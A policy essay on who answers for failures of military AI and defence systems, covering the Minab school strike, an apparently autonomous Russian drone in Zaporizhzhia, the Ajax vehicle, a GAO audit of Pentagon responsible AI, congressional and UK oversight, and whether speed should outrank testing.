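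In April 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed suppliers' protection from lawsuits in *Hencely v. Fluor*. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for Fluor, a military contractor, carried out a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist, was badly hurt when he confronted the bomber, and he sued Fluor for failing to supervise its employee. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al*, the lower courts dismissed the case because it arose in a war zone. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal by six votes to three. The law firm Bracewell (2026) says the majority held that state law can apply if the government neither required nor authorised what the contractor did. Hencely's case can now go ahead, but he has not won damages.

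Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) explains that courts will now have to look at exactly what the contractor did. Suppose an AI supplier breaks its contract by installing an untested update, and the software then sends a convoy down a mined road. Injured soldiers could argue that nobody authorised the update. But if the Pentagon had demanded the new version within 30 days and agreed to skip some tests, that order could both increase the risk and protect the supplier, which could say that it did as it was told.

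### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon investigated but has not published its report, so the fullest account comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

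The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 satellite images showed walls and separate entrances, and by 2018 they showed a football pitch and play markings. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026), a US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the database. When the war began, some personnel at US Central Command reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or conflicting intelligence. Maven's maker, Palantir, reportedly added tools to do this after the strike.

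Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and that nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Officials said Maven helped condense hours of work on target lists into minutes.

The claims about the strike have very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Strong: weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, although the US administration first blamed Iran |
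| The targeting database was out of date | Anonymous officials describing the unpublished investigation, and consistent with commercial satellite images |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Anonymous officials describing the same investigation |
| Maven malfunctioned, or chose the school by itself | No public evidence, and Palantir says its software was not at fault |
| The strike was a war crime | A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" so, the White House dismissed its report, and no court has ruled |

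Early reports that an algorithm identified the target now look incomplete. The algorithm may have put the school on a list, but people had labelled the site as military years earlier. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, blames both the people who failed to update the database and the people who built a system fast enough to make that failure deadly.

The responsibility gap here is very small. Any designer could foresee that old data would produce wrong targets, and an analyst had seen the evidence seven years earlier. Assigning blame is difficult because many people made partial mistakes and each can point to someone else. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to the Bloomberg report quoted in the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If its contract says the same,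 someone in the government was responsible for identifying those deficiencies, and the Pentagon should be able to name that person.

Lack of time is only a partial excuse. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets against recent satellite images would take 500 hours, or a week's work for about 13 people. Planners may have received some targets too late to check them this way, but this one had been in the database for years. The leaders who cut the civilian-harm teams and set the pace of the attack therefore have as much to explain as the officer who approved the target.

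The legal case against the state looks stronger than the case against any individual. An officer who honestly believed that the school was a barracks would have a defence to most war-crimes charges, though a weaker one if they had ignored obvious signs. The UN mission's "reasonable grounds" standard is also much lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. Showing that the United States failed in its duty to verify the target would not require proof of intent, but the families have almost nowhere to bring that claim. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court, and US law bars most claims against the government over combat abroad. The families could try suing Palantir, but they would have to show that a fault in the software, and not just in the data, caused the deaths.

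The Pentagon has been more open before. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Within seven months the Pentagon had published a redacted report of its investigation and disciplined 16 people. It brought no criminal charges. The charity thought this far too lenient, but outsiders could at least read what had gone wrong.

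### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, the youngest a 19-year-old student. Operators had directed the drone to that station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which draws on New York Times reporting. The drone then chose its final target, probably a propane tank, but failed to get around a nearby building. War on the Rocks therefore goes too far in calling it a weapon with no human involvement.

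The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officers and from specialists who examined the wreckage. They found no antennas for remote control, and they reported finding a small Nvidia computer that held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs. The conclusion that no person was steering at the end is a fairly strong inference, but it comes from one side in the war, and outsiders cannot check what the Russian operators knew or intended.

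If the account is right, the case does little to support the idea of a responsibility gap. People decided to attack a petrol station, and other people trained the drone to recognise fuel tanks. If the station was supplying the Russian army's enemies, it may have been a lawful target, and the remaining question is whether the attackers took enough care to protect civilians. If it was not, they attacked a civilian site, and the drone's choice between one tank and another hardly matters. The final collision resembles a guidance failure in an ordinary missile.

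The case would be harder if the operators had sent the drone to an army depot 20 kilometres away, with no sign in testing that it might stray, and it had flown to the petrol station instead. They would have had no reason to expect civilian deaths there, so the person to question would be whoever approved the drone for use within range of a city. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* points out that armies have had a human confirm each target partly to make clear who is responsible. Without that step, a state has to base responsibility on an earlier decision.

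Nvidia is part of the causal chain, but it is hard to blame the company for this attack. The computer is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia says it does not sell the computer in Russia and cannot track resales. This defence gets somewhat weaker each time the computer turns up in a Russian weapon, because the company knows more about where its products go. It could, for example, demand better records from its distributors, even though it could not trace every unit.

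The victims' families have slightly better legal prospects than the families in Minab. Ukraine belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the court can investigate crimes committed there, though it is unlikely to gain custody of the Russian officers. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, has also set up a register of damage where Ukrainians can file claims. It works a little like Crootof's proposal, since claimants don't have to identify the soldier who harmed them, but it has no money to pay claims.

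### Ajax and the false reassurance

When a programme fails without any strike taking place, the question is who misjudged whether the equipment was ready. The decision to release Ajax, a British armoured vehicle built by General Dynamics, is among the most thoroughly investigated of recent years, though Ajax is not an AI system.

The Ministry of Defence received the first warnings about noise and vibration in December 2018. Janes reports that an official review in 2021 found a culture that gave safety less importance than cost and time. A second review, by the lawyer Clive Sheldon in 2023, found that senior officials had too easily dismissed the people working most closely on the vehicle. According to Civil Service World, staff had needed courage to report their concerns outside their chain of command. The ministry accepted 15 of Sheldon's 24 recommendations in full and the other nine in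 principle.

On 4 November 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard was about to declare the Ajax vehicle ready for operations. He asked five leaders about the safety risk, and Jonathan Simcock, an engineer who later reviewed the programme, called this an "unusual step", according to *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026). The five were the programme's senior responsible owner, the head of the Army and his deputy, the general in charge of the Field Army, and the ministry's National Armaments Director. They told him that the problems were in the past. UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures* reports that Pollard later said senior personnel had called the vehicle "demonstrably safe".

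Within three weeks the Army had to stop an exercise on Salisbury Plain because more than 30 soldiers had symptoms, including vomiting and shaking. Most of the symptoms were temporary. Investigators blamed a combination of factors, including technical faults, uneven training, cold and poor air inside the vehicle.

Blame began to shift to the crews. A senior officer claimed that they had not used or maintained the vehicles according to the specifications, Ward of the radio station LBC reported. The ministry told MPs that it had no safety concerns if soldiers operated Ajax correctly, which included maintenance checks every time they stopped. The chairman of the Public Accounts Committee called this "an insult to intelligence", Dartford reports in *MPs question if Army’s £6.3 billion Ajax armoured vehicle will ever be…*. The crews were a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure,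 and they had also suffered the injuries. If crews cannot follow a rule in battle, the fault lies in the vehicle or in the decision to release it.

In January 2026 Pollard removed the senior responsible owner and withdrew the declaration. *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) reports that he said briefings to ministers "did not reflect the full breadth" of the risks. No comparable penalty for the other four leaders seems to have become public. Pollard kept his job. General Dynamics must report to his office on quality every 30 days, but it also received a long-term support contract when the ministry added £2.2 billion to the budget in November. The ministry says most of that money is for support it had always planned.

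Simcock's review, the third of the programme, appeared on the same day as the new funding. He found that the vehicles had been well short of what real operations would require, and that leaders had often disregarded staff concerns. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers. He blamed culture more than individuals, because the same problems had persisted through a complete change of leadership since Sheldon's review.

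If Simcock is right, removing one official was at most a small part of the remedy. That official may have deserved removal for incomplete briefings, but the next one will work in the same culture. Someone should still answer for a "systemic" failure. After Sheldon's review, the ministry's leaders knew that bad news was not reaching the top. Someone should have been accountable for fixing that by a deadline, and Pollard could then have asked that person in November 2025 whether it was fixed.

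His question to the five leaders was also a weaker check than it appeared. If they had all relied on the same briefing, asking five was little better than asking one. A driver who had spent a week in the vehicle could have told him more.

### Records made before a failure

An investigator can use a machine's logs to reconstruct what it did, but not to find out who decided to give it that work. People have to record that beforehand, because memories fade and everyone involved has a reason to understate their role. Without such records, nobody could tell which human bore the "ultimate" responsibility that the Senate bill would require.

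| Record | When someone makes it | Case in which it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the system, on what evidence and with what limits | Before release | Ajax |
| Unresolved objections, and a named person's answer to each | Before release | Ajax |
| Who last checked that the target was military, when and with what images | Before approval of the strike | Minab |
| Which checks the software makes and which it leaves to people | In the contract and in training | Minab |
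| The area, time limit and target types for an autonomous weapon, and who set them | Before launch | Zaporizhzhia |
| Who specified each feature, and what dangers the supplier disclosed | Before purchase and each update | Lawsuits under *Boyle* |

The analyst's note about the school existed for seven years but protected nobody because it was in the wrong place. An objection should be attached to the target or system it concerns, and the software should block approval until a named person has answered it. A copy should be stored outside the programme so the people it might embarrass can't edit it.

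Officials who expect an investigator to read every word may write as little as possible, or bury a warning among 50 trivial ones. Specific questions make both harder. A general who is asked whether a vehicle is safe can honestly say yes and mean that he has heard of no recent trouble. But he has to give two numbers or admit that he doesn't know if the question is how many crews have driven it for eight days in a row and how many felt ill.

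## Checks by legislatures, auditors and the public

Records of who decided what are of little use if only the defence ministry can read them. Everyone in the ministry who tests, approves or monitors a system ultimately answers to the same minister, but legislators, auditors, judges and journalists do not, so they can act on a finding that the minister would rather ignore.

Legislatures, auditors and the public are limited as checks because they usually get involved after a decision has been made, and because they depend on the defence ministry for most of their information, much of which is secret.

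### What secrecy does to each check

| Check | What it can do | What secrecy does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Change the law, withhold money and question officials | Members who hear secret evidence cannot repeat it to voters |
| Auditor | Read files and interview staff | Auditors with clearance can see secret files, but must leave them out of the public report |
| Court | Order disclosure or compensation | The government may withhold the evidence that a claimant needs |
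| Press | Publish what insiders reveal | Sources risk prosecution, and readers cannot check their accounts |

A court may be unable to tell whether secrecy is protecting the country or sparing officials embarrassment. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The government refused to hand over the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance at length and contained few details of the secret equipment. British judges can now examine secret evidence in closed hearings, which makes this mistake less likely, but claimants still can't respond to evidence they haven't seen.

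Journalists do not need permission to report, and they are often the quickest check. Most of what the public knows about the Minab school strike and the Lavender system comes from anonymous sources. These accounts can be incomplete, as the early ones about Minab were, and often only the ministry can correct them.

Congress can get some of the information the Pentagon withholds by asking its suppliers. In November 2026 President Trump told federal contractors to inform the White House of such requests and work with it on them, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A company such as Palantir may still answer, but it will probably be more cautious if a major customer helps prepare the reply.

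### The military exclusion from civil AI law

Civil AI laws could have provided an outside regulator, but they mostly exclude military uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not cover systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The act will require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to manage the software's risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, but it places none of these duties on an army that uses similar software to rank people as possible militants. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

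The exclusion has limits. If police start using a military system, the act applies to that use. Google sells Gemini to the general public, so it keeps its duties as the model's supplier even if an army is among its customers. An army may therefore benefit from safety documents that a supplier wrote for civilian regulators, although they will contain little about targeting.

Defenders of the EU AI Act's exclusion for military systems argue that national security is the responsibility of member states and that war has its own body of law. A civil regulator would also need security clearances and knowledge of weapons. These are good reasons for separate military rules, but each state would have to write its own, and the act does not require it to.

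American transparency rules have a similar gap. Federal agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense is exempt, as GAO notes in a study of generative AI. The figure of 378 use cases therefore comes from what officials told auditors, and there is no public inventory to check it against. The officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

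### Voluntary international commitments

International commitments on military AI are mostly voluntary, and support for those from the best-known series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has fallen. The summits began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the documents from each of the first two. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China were not. The signatories accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

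A separate declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, has nearly 60 supporters. They promise that senior officials will oversee the most dangerous uses and that operators will be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Neither set of promises comes with inspectors or penalties.

In November 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. A 20-second approval of a target would probably comply with the agreement as Bessent described it.

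A stricter agreement would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone looks the same whether or not its software waits for a person's approval, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Voluntary commitments are probably more useful within the countries that make them. A British MP can ask ministers what they have done about each of the 20 principles, because Britain signed them.

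### The American audit of October 2026

GAO's audit of responsible AI at the Pentagon is the most detailed outside check so far on a large military AI programme. GAO began the audit in September 2024 at a Senate committee's request and published the results on 14 October 2026.

The auditors measured the department against its own standards: a set of ethical principles from 2020, six "tenets" from a 2021 memo, and a 2022 plan that divided the work into 64 efforts. The tenets cover matters such as oversight, testing, monitoring and training. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a formal instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. A programme that ignored them would therefore not necessarily have broken a rule.

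GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI use case. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
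| Requirements for the use case | Four said that none matched the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies in the component's guidance | Nine had set them up or started to |
| Oversight activities in the component's guidance | Seven had taken steps |

The four projects that had found no risks should worry an overseer more than the six that had found some, since almost every military system carries some risk in use and finding risks is part of a development team's job. The three "don't know" answers look bad because a team has to plan monitoring before release. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly excuse them.

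In written answers, the Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous work takes place. The Air Force reported that too little information was available about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' models.

GAO also found that the central office was short of staff. The department authorised ten responsible-AI posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026, or one person for every 126 reported use cases. In April 2026, four years after the plan, 29 of its 64 efforts were still incomplete.

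The Responsible AI Working Council, which coordinates this work across the department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including the toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO about problems in this period that working together could have eased. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating its part of the 2022 plan. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, told a hearing in May 2025 that the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times. The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it must meet.

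### What ten cases cannot show

The ten use cases make up less than 3% of the 378 that the department reported, and GAO warned that they cannot show how common the problems are. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The answers also came from officials describing their own projects. A team that reports no risks may have built a safe system or may not have looked for risks, and readers can't tell which from a survey. Likewise, the finding that seven expected monitoring shows only what teams intended, not whether anyone later read the logs.

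The survey is also out of date because it ran from June to August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and before the January 2026 strategy made speed the priority. Nearly all of it took place while the council was not meeting, so cooperation may have improved since. A two-year audit cannot keep up with models that change every few months. It is better at finding persistent problems, such as vacant posts and a council without a charter, that will affect future models.

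The standards GAO audits against may also change. The January strategy says responsible AI means using models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, and it directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring existing AI policy into line. If the department rewrites its tenets, a future audit could find better compliance with weaker standards.

### The department's response

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both in an email. But officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during the current reorganisation, so the second agreement may have little effect. The department had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication, and did not answer when NPR asked when it would.

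GAO cannot force an agency to act, but it can keep a recommendation open and publish what happens, which sometimes works. GAO judged that the department had met a recommendation from a 2022 audit by setting up a yearly review of its AI strategy. The department has made less progress on a later recommendation to set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce. It sent a plan in August 2024, but GAO had received nothing further by September 2025. Two examples prove little, but they suggest that the department finds it easier to write a new procedure than to count or hire people.

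GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two earlier recommendations, one on the timetable and one on defining which organisations are responsible for working together on AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee had gone further in June 2026 by including a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

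| Provision | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control | A more specific version of "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| The system must give its controllers adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets | Evidence for investigators |
| The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons becomes law | Protection from officials who want to drop it |
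| The operational test office checks that systems work as expected against enemies who adapt | A legal duty for an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut |
| A repository holds data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A common record for the whole department |
| AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | A ban that only Congress could lift |

Putting the senior review into law may be the most important change. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only the department's own rules, so it would lose any power it has over the review. The deputy secretary could probably still grant urgent waivers if the law copied the directive's provision for them.

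The nuclear ban would change less in practice, since the United States, Britain and France already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Senate text also would not prevent AI from producing a false warning of attack, which a president could have minutes to assess. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false.

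### Whether the framework is too weak or too restrictive

Critics who want the committee to go further point to what it left out. The draft does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, so it would encourage the military to buy more of the weapons it regulates. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, calls for "robust guardrails" in the final act.

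The duty to record targeting logic may also achieve less than its supporters hope. A log can show which image a drone captured and how closely the model matched it to a tank, but usually not why the model produced that result. It would help an investigator who suspects that old data caused an error, as in Minab, more than one who suspects a fault in the model.

The argument that the framework is too restrictive starts from Hegseth's complaint that the department works on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Congress revises defence law about once a year, so a badly worded rule could block a useful weapon for at least that long. One example is the requirement that operators be able to intervene. Armies want autonomous drones largely because enemies jam the radio links operators would need to do so. If the law required a working link throughout an attack, it would rule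 out these drones where they are most useful. But if a commander could comply by setting the area and time limit before launch, the rule would add little to current policy.

Both complaints therefore depend on what "intervene" means, and Congress should define the term. For example, it could require a live link wherever civilians are likely to be present and, elsewhere, accept limits set before launch.

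OpenAI, a major supplier, backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses and says its Pentagon contracts already forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in such a law because it would bind competitors too. The law would also spare suppliers a dispute like Anthropic's, since they would no longer have to defend the limit themselves.

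### The defence bill after the November elections

The House of Representatives passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate bill a week earlier for the same reason. The votes are therefore poor evidence of how much support the AI framework has.

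The House is probably less keen than the Senate on detailed rules. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the House bill more favourable to industry and the Senate bill more rigid. The Senate bill would impose many reporting duties, limit officials' travel until they meet set objectives, and authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists the new command among the unresolved differences between the two bills. It is unclear how much of the AI framework the House will accept.

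The senators behind the framework have also raised concerns outside the bill. On 21 September Reed, Coons and Mark Warner wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies had prioritised AI adoption and "experimentation" over effective governance. As members of the minority, they could ask questions but could not issue subpoenas on their own.

Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January. Adam Smith, his likely counterpart in the House, has made oversight of the department his top priority and wants to revive an investigations subcommittee.

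Staff of the two committees have been negotiating a joint text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December congressional leaders expected to release it within days, with curbs on chip exports to China attached. The negotiations were private, so outsiders could not yet tell whether the AI framework had survived. If Congress does not pass a final act by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new committees start again.

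Reed could put the framework into next year's bill if negotiators drop it from this one. However, the president could veto that bill, and the Democrats alone do not have the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto.

### Scrutiny in the United Kingdom

The British Parliament has weaker tools than Congress. It passes no detailed annual law on how the Ministry of Defence must work, and ministers can change JSP 936, the policy on military AI, without a vote. Most of its influence comes from asking questions in public.

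The UK Parliament's committees have raised different concerns. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons urged the government to "proceed with caution" and to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined to adopt one. In January 2025 the Commons Defence Committee mainly criticised the Ministry of Defence for adopting AI too slowly. The Lords committee was temporary, so it could not check a year later what had changed. The Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material, but it mostly covers the intelligence agencies.

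The National Audit Office (NAO) is the nearest British equivalent of GAO. It is independent of the government, has a legal right to the documents it needs, and reports to Parliament on value for money. It cannot question the merits of a policy, so it could examine whether the Digital Targeting Web works, but not whether Britain should have one. The NAO reported on Ajax in 2022, but it does not seem to have published a study of military AI like GAO's. Such a study could sensibly start with the annual statements of assurance that each defence organisation writes under JSP 936.

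Members of the public can request information from the ministry under the Freedom of Information Act. The ministry can refuse if an answer would harm defence, national security or a company's commercial interests, though it usually has to weigh this against the public interest. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about secrecy and reliance on private contractors, either of which can give the ministry grounds to refuse.

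Poor records can also give the ministry grounds to refuse an information request. A department may refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which the rules treat as 24 hours of staff time. At one minute per document, staff could search 1,440 documents in that time. The ministry does not track which policy documents it used AI to prepare, so it could probably refuse a request to identify them.

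In the worst cases, secrecy disables several checks at once. In 2022 a defence official accidentally leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain. In September 2023 the defence ministry obtained a court order that barred the press from reporting the leak or the order itself. The ministry had a serious reason, because the Taliban might have used the list to find people. But most MPs did not know about the leak or the secret relocation scheme that followed, so they could not question either. A judge decided to lift the order in May 2024, but the Court of Appeal kept it in place. It ended in July 2025, after a review for the ministry concluded that the danger was smaller than officials had believed.

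## Whether speed should outrank safety

Testing, senior approval, monitoring and parliamentary scrutiny all take time, and troops usually do without the system in the meantime. In its strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth, who signed the memo, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that therefore "speed wins". He gave no estimate of either risk. In 2022 the department's policy was that careful assurance would itself speed up adoption.

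Hegseth's case rests on four premises:

1. Rivals are racing to put AI into their armed forces.
2. A military that adopts AI faster gains an advantage in war.
3. Assurance takes a significant amount of time.
4. Developers can correct failures as they appear.

Even if all four are true, whether speed should come first also depends on how much the time lost to testing matters compared with the failures that testing would have prevented. The answer is likely to differ between a chatbot that writes memos and a tool that recommends targets.

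### Whether rivals are racing

China is trying to put AI into its armed forces. Its government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its military writers expect future wars to be "intelligentized". In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from Chinese procurement records that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the United States was spending at the time.

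It is much less clear how fast China is getting working systems to its troops. Procurement records show what an army buys but not whether the equipment works, and the most useful records are secret. In 2024 the same centre reviewed 59 articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about poor military data, weak testing and AI that commanders could not trust. If they were right, China faces the same assurance problems as the United States and may be no better at solving them. The evidence about Russia is more direct, since investigators have examined the wreckage of its autonomous drones.

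Governments have misjudged arms races before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was far ahead.

American officials believe they are ahead this time too. "The U.S. tech sector is ahead. It's going to stay ahead," said Cameron Stanley, who runs the Chief Digital and AI Office, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. If so, the United States can spend a few weeks on testing with less risk than a country that is behind. Stanley could reply that the lead belongs to American companies, and that the armed forces will waste it if they are slow to adopt those companies' products. That is a fair point, but its strength depends on how useful the products are to the armed forces.

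Stanley was responding to calls for a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. Stanley said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

That reply, whatever its merits, is about developing new models and has little bearing on whether the Pentagon should test the models it already has. An American company can keep improving its models while the Army spends a month testing whether the current one can plan a supply route.

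According to MeriTalk, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told a conference in October that "we can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears". His reason was that attackers will use AI whatever rules the Army adopts. But the Army's cyber command gives its AI agents more freedom only after people have checked their work, so in practice the Army is adopting AI while taking precautions.

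Competition may also affect how carefully officials judge the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the Pentagon's National Defense University, warns that pressure to adopt AI quickly can reduce an institution's tolerance for "deep evaluation". This warning is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the January memo does list test and evaluation among the "blockers".

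### What AI has achieved in Ukraine and Iran

The best evidence that AI brings a military advantage comes from small drones in Ukraine. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, causing the drone to miss. A drone with software that locks on to a target can finish its attack without the link. In a 2025 report for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate at 10–20% for manually flown drones and 70–80% for drones with autonomous guidance. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of drones would hit five times as many targets with autonomous guidance.

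These are estimates, and the people best placed to make them build and use the drones, so they may remember successes better than failures. Both armies can also defeat jamming without AI by steering drones through a long fibre-optic cable. AI offers less of an advantage where cable drones are available, although a cable limits a drone's range and can snag. Even if the true gain is half as large as Bondar's figures suggest, waiting a year for this software would have done an army serious harm.

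The evidence from the war with Iran is about how quickly the United States could attack. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that the Maven Smart System helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time by getting information to senior commanders faster. More strikes are an advantage only if they hit the right targets and if hitting them sooner matters. There is little public evidence on either point, and one of the early strikes hit a school in Minab. The United States and Israel also had far stronger air forces than Iran, so they could probably have attacked most of the same targets at a slower pace.

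The richer side also doesn't always have the advantage. War on the Rocks points out that in both wars much smaller militaries have fought effectively against larger ones with cheap, precise systems. That supports Hegseth's argument in one respect, because a large military that ignores such systems could lose its lead. But it supports getting a few proven tools to the front quickly, while Hegseth's memo covers everything from drone swarms to office chatbots. The success of a guidance system in Ukraine is almost no help in estimating how much the Pentagon would lose by testing a chatbot for another month.

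### How much time testing takes

American officials have complained for decades that testing delays weapons. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that DOT&E, the operational test office, was impeding reform through unnecessary oversight and excessive reporting. When the department proposed reducing the office's authority the following year, GAO opposed the changes because they were aimed at "perceived rather than documented problems".

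In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 40 major weapons programmes with significant delays. ExecutiveGov reports that testing had contributed to the delay in only seven, and was not a principal cause in any. J. Michael Gilmore, who directed the test office at the time, concluded that programmes are more likely to be late because of what the tests find than because of the testing itself. His office later extended the analysis to 115 programmes and reached the same conclusion, according to Inside Defense.

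A test office has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) also found that the office's oversight had caused only limited increases in cost and schedule. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015), from a campaign group that favours strong oversight, stresses another GAO finding, that programmes that started production before testing was finished often took longer and cost more because they had to modify weapons they had already built.

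This is good evidence about ships and aircraft, but it may not hold for AI. Three months of testing is 2.5% of a ten-year aircraft programme, but half the useful life of a language model that its supplier replaces every six months. Testing can therefore leave a model out of date before anyone uses it. This is probably the best argument for Hegseth's position, and the older studies can't refute it.

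But cutting testers is a poor way to save that time. In 2025 Hegseth halved DOT&E's staff and ended its contractor support, which included work by a research institute, according to CBS News. GAO has since found that the changes streamlined some processes, so his complaint that the office caused delays was partly justified. But it also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The law still requires major weapons to complete operational testing before full production, so with fewer people to review the tests, programmes will either wait longer or be checked less thoroughly.

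Automation may save more time than staff cuts. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is testing AI agents that write parts of the documents needed for a security approval. Stanley said the agents could do many compliance tasks for which people now type out "massive pages of documents". Using them for the typing seems sensible, as long as a person still decides whether the answers are true.
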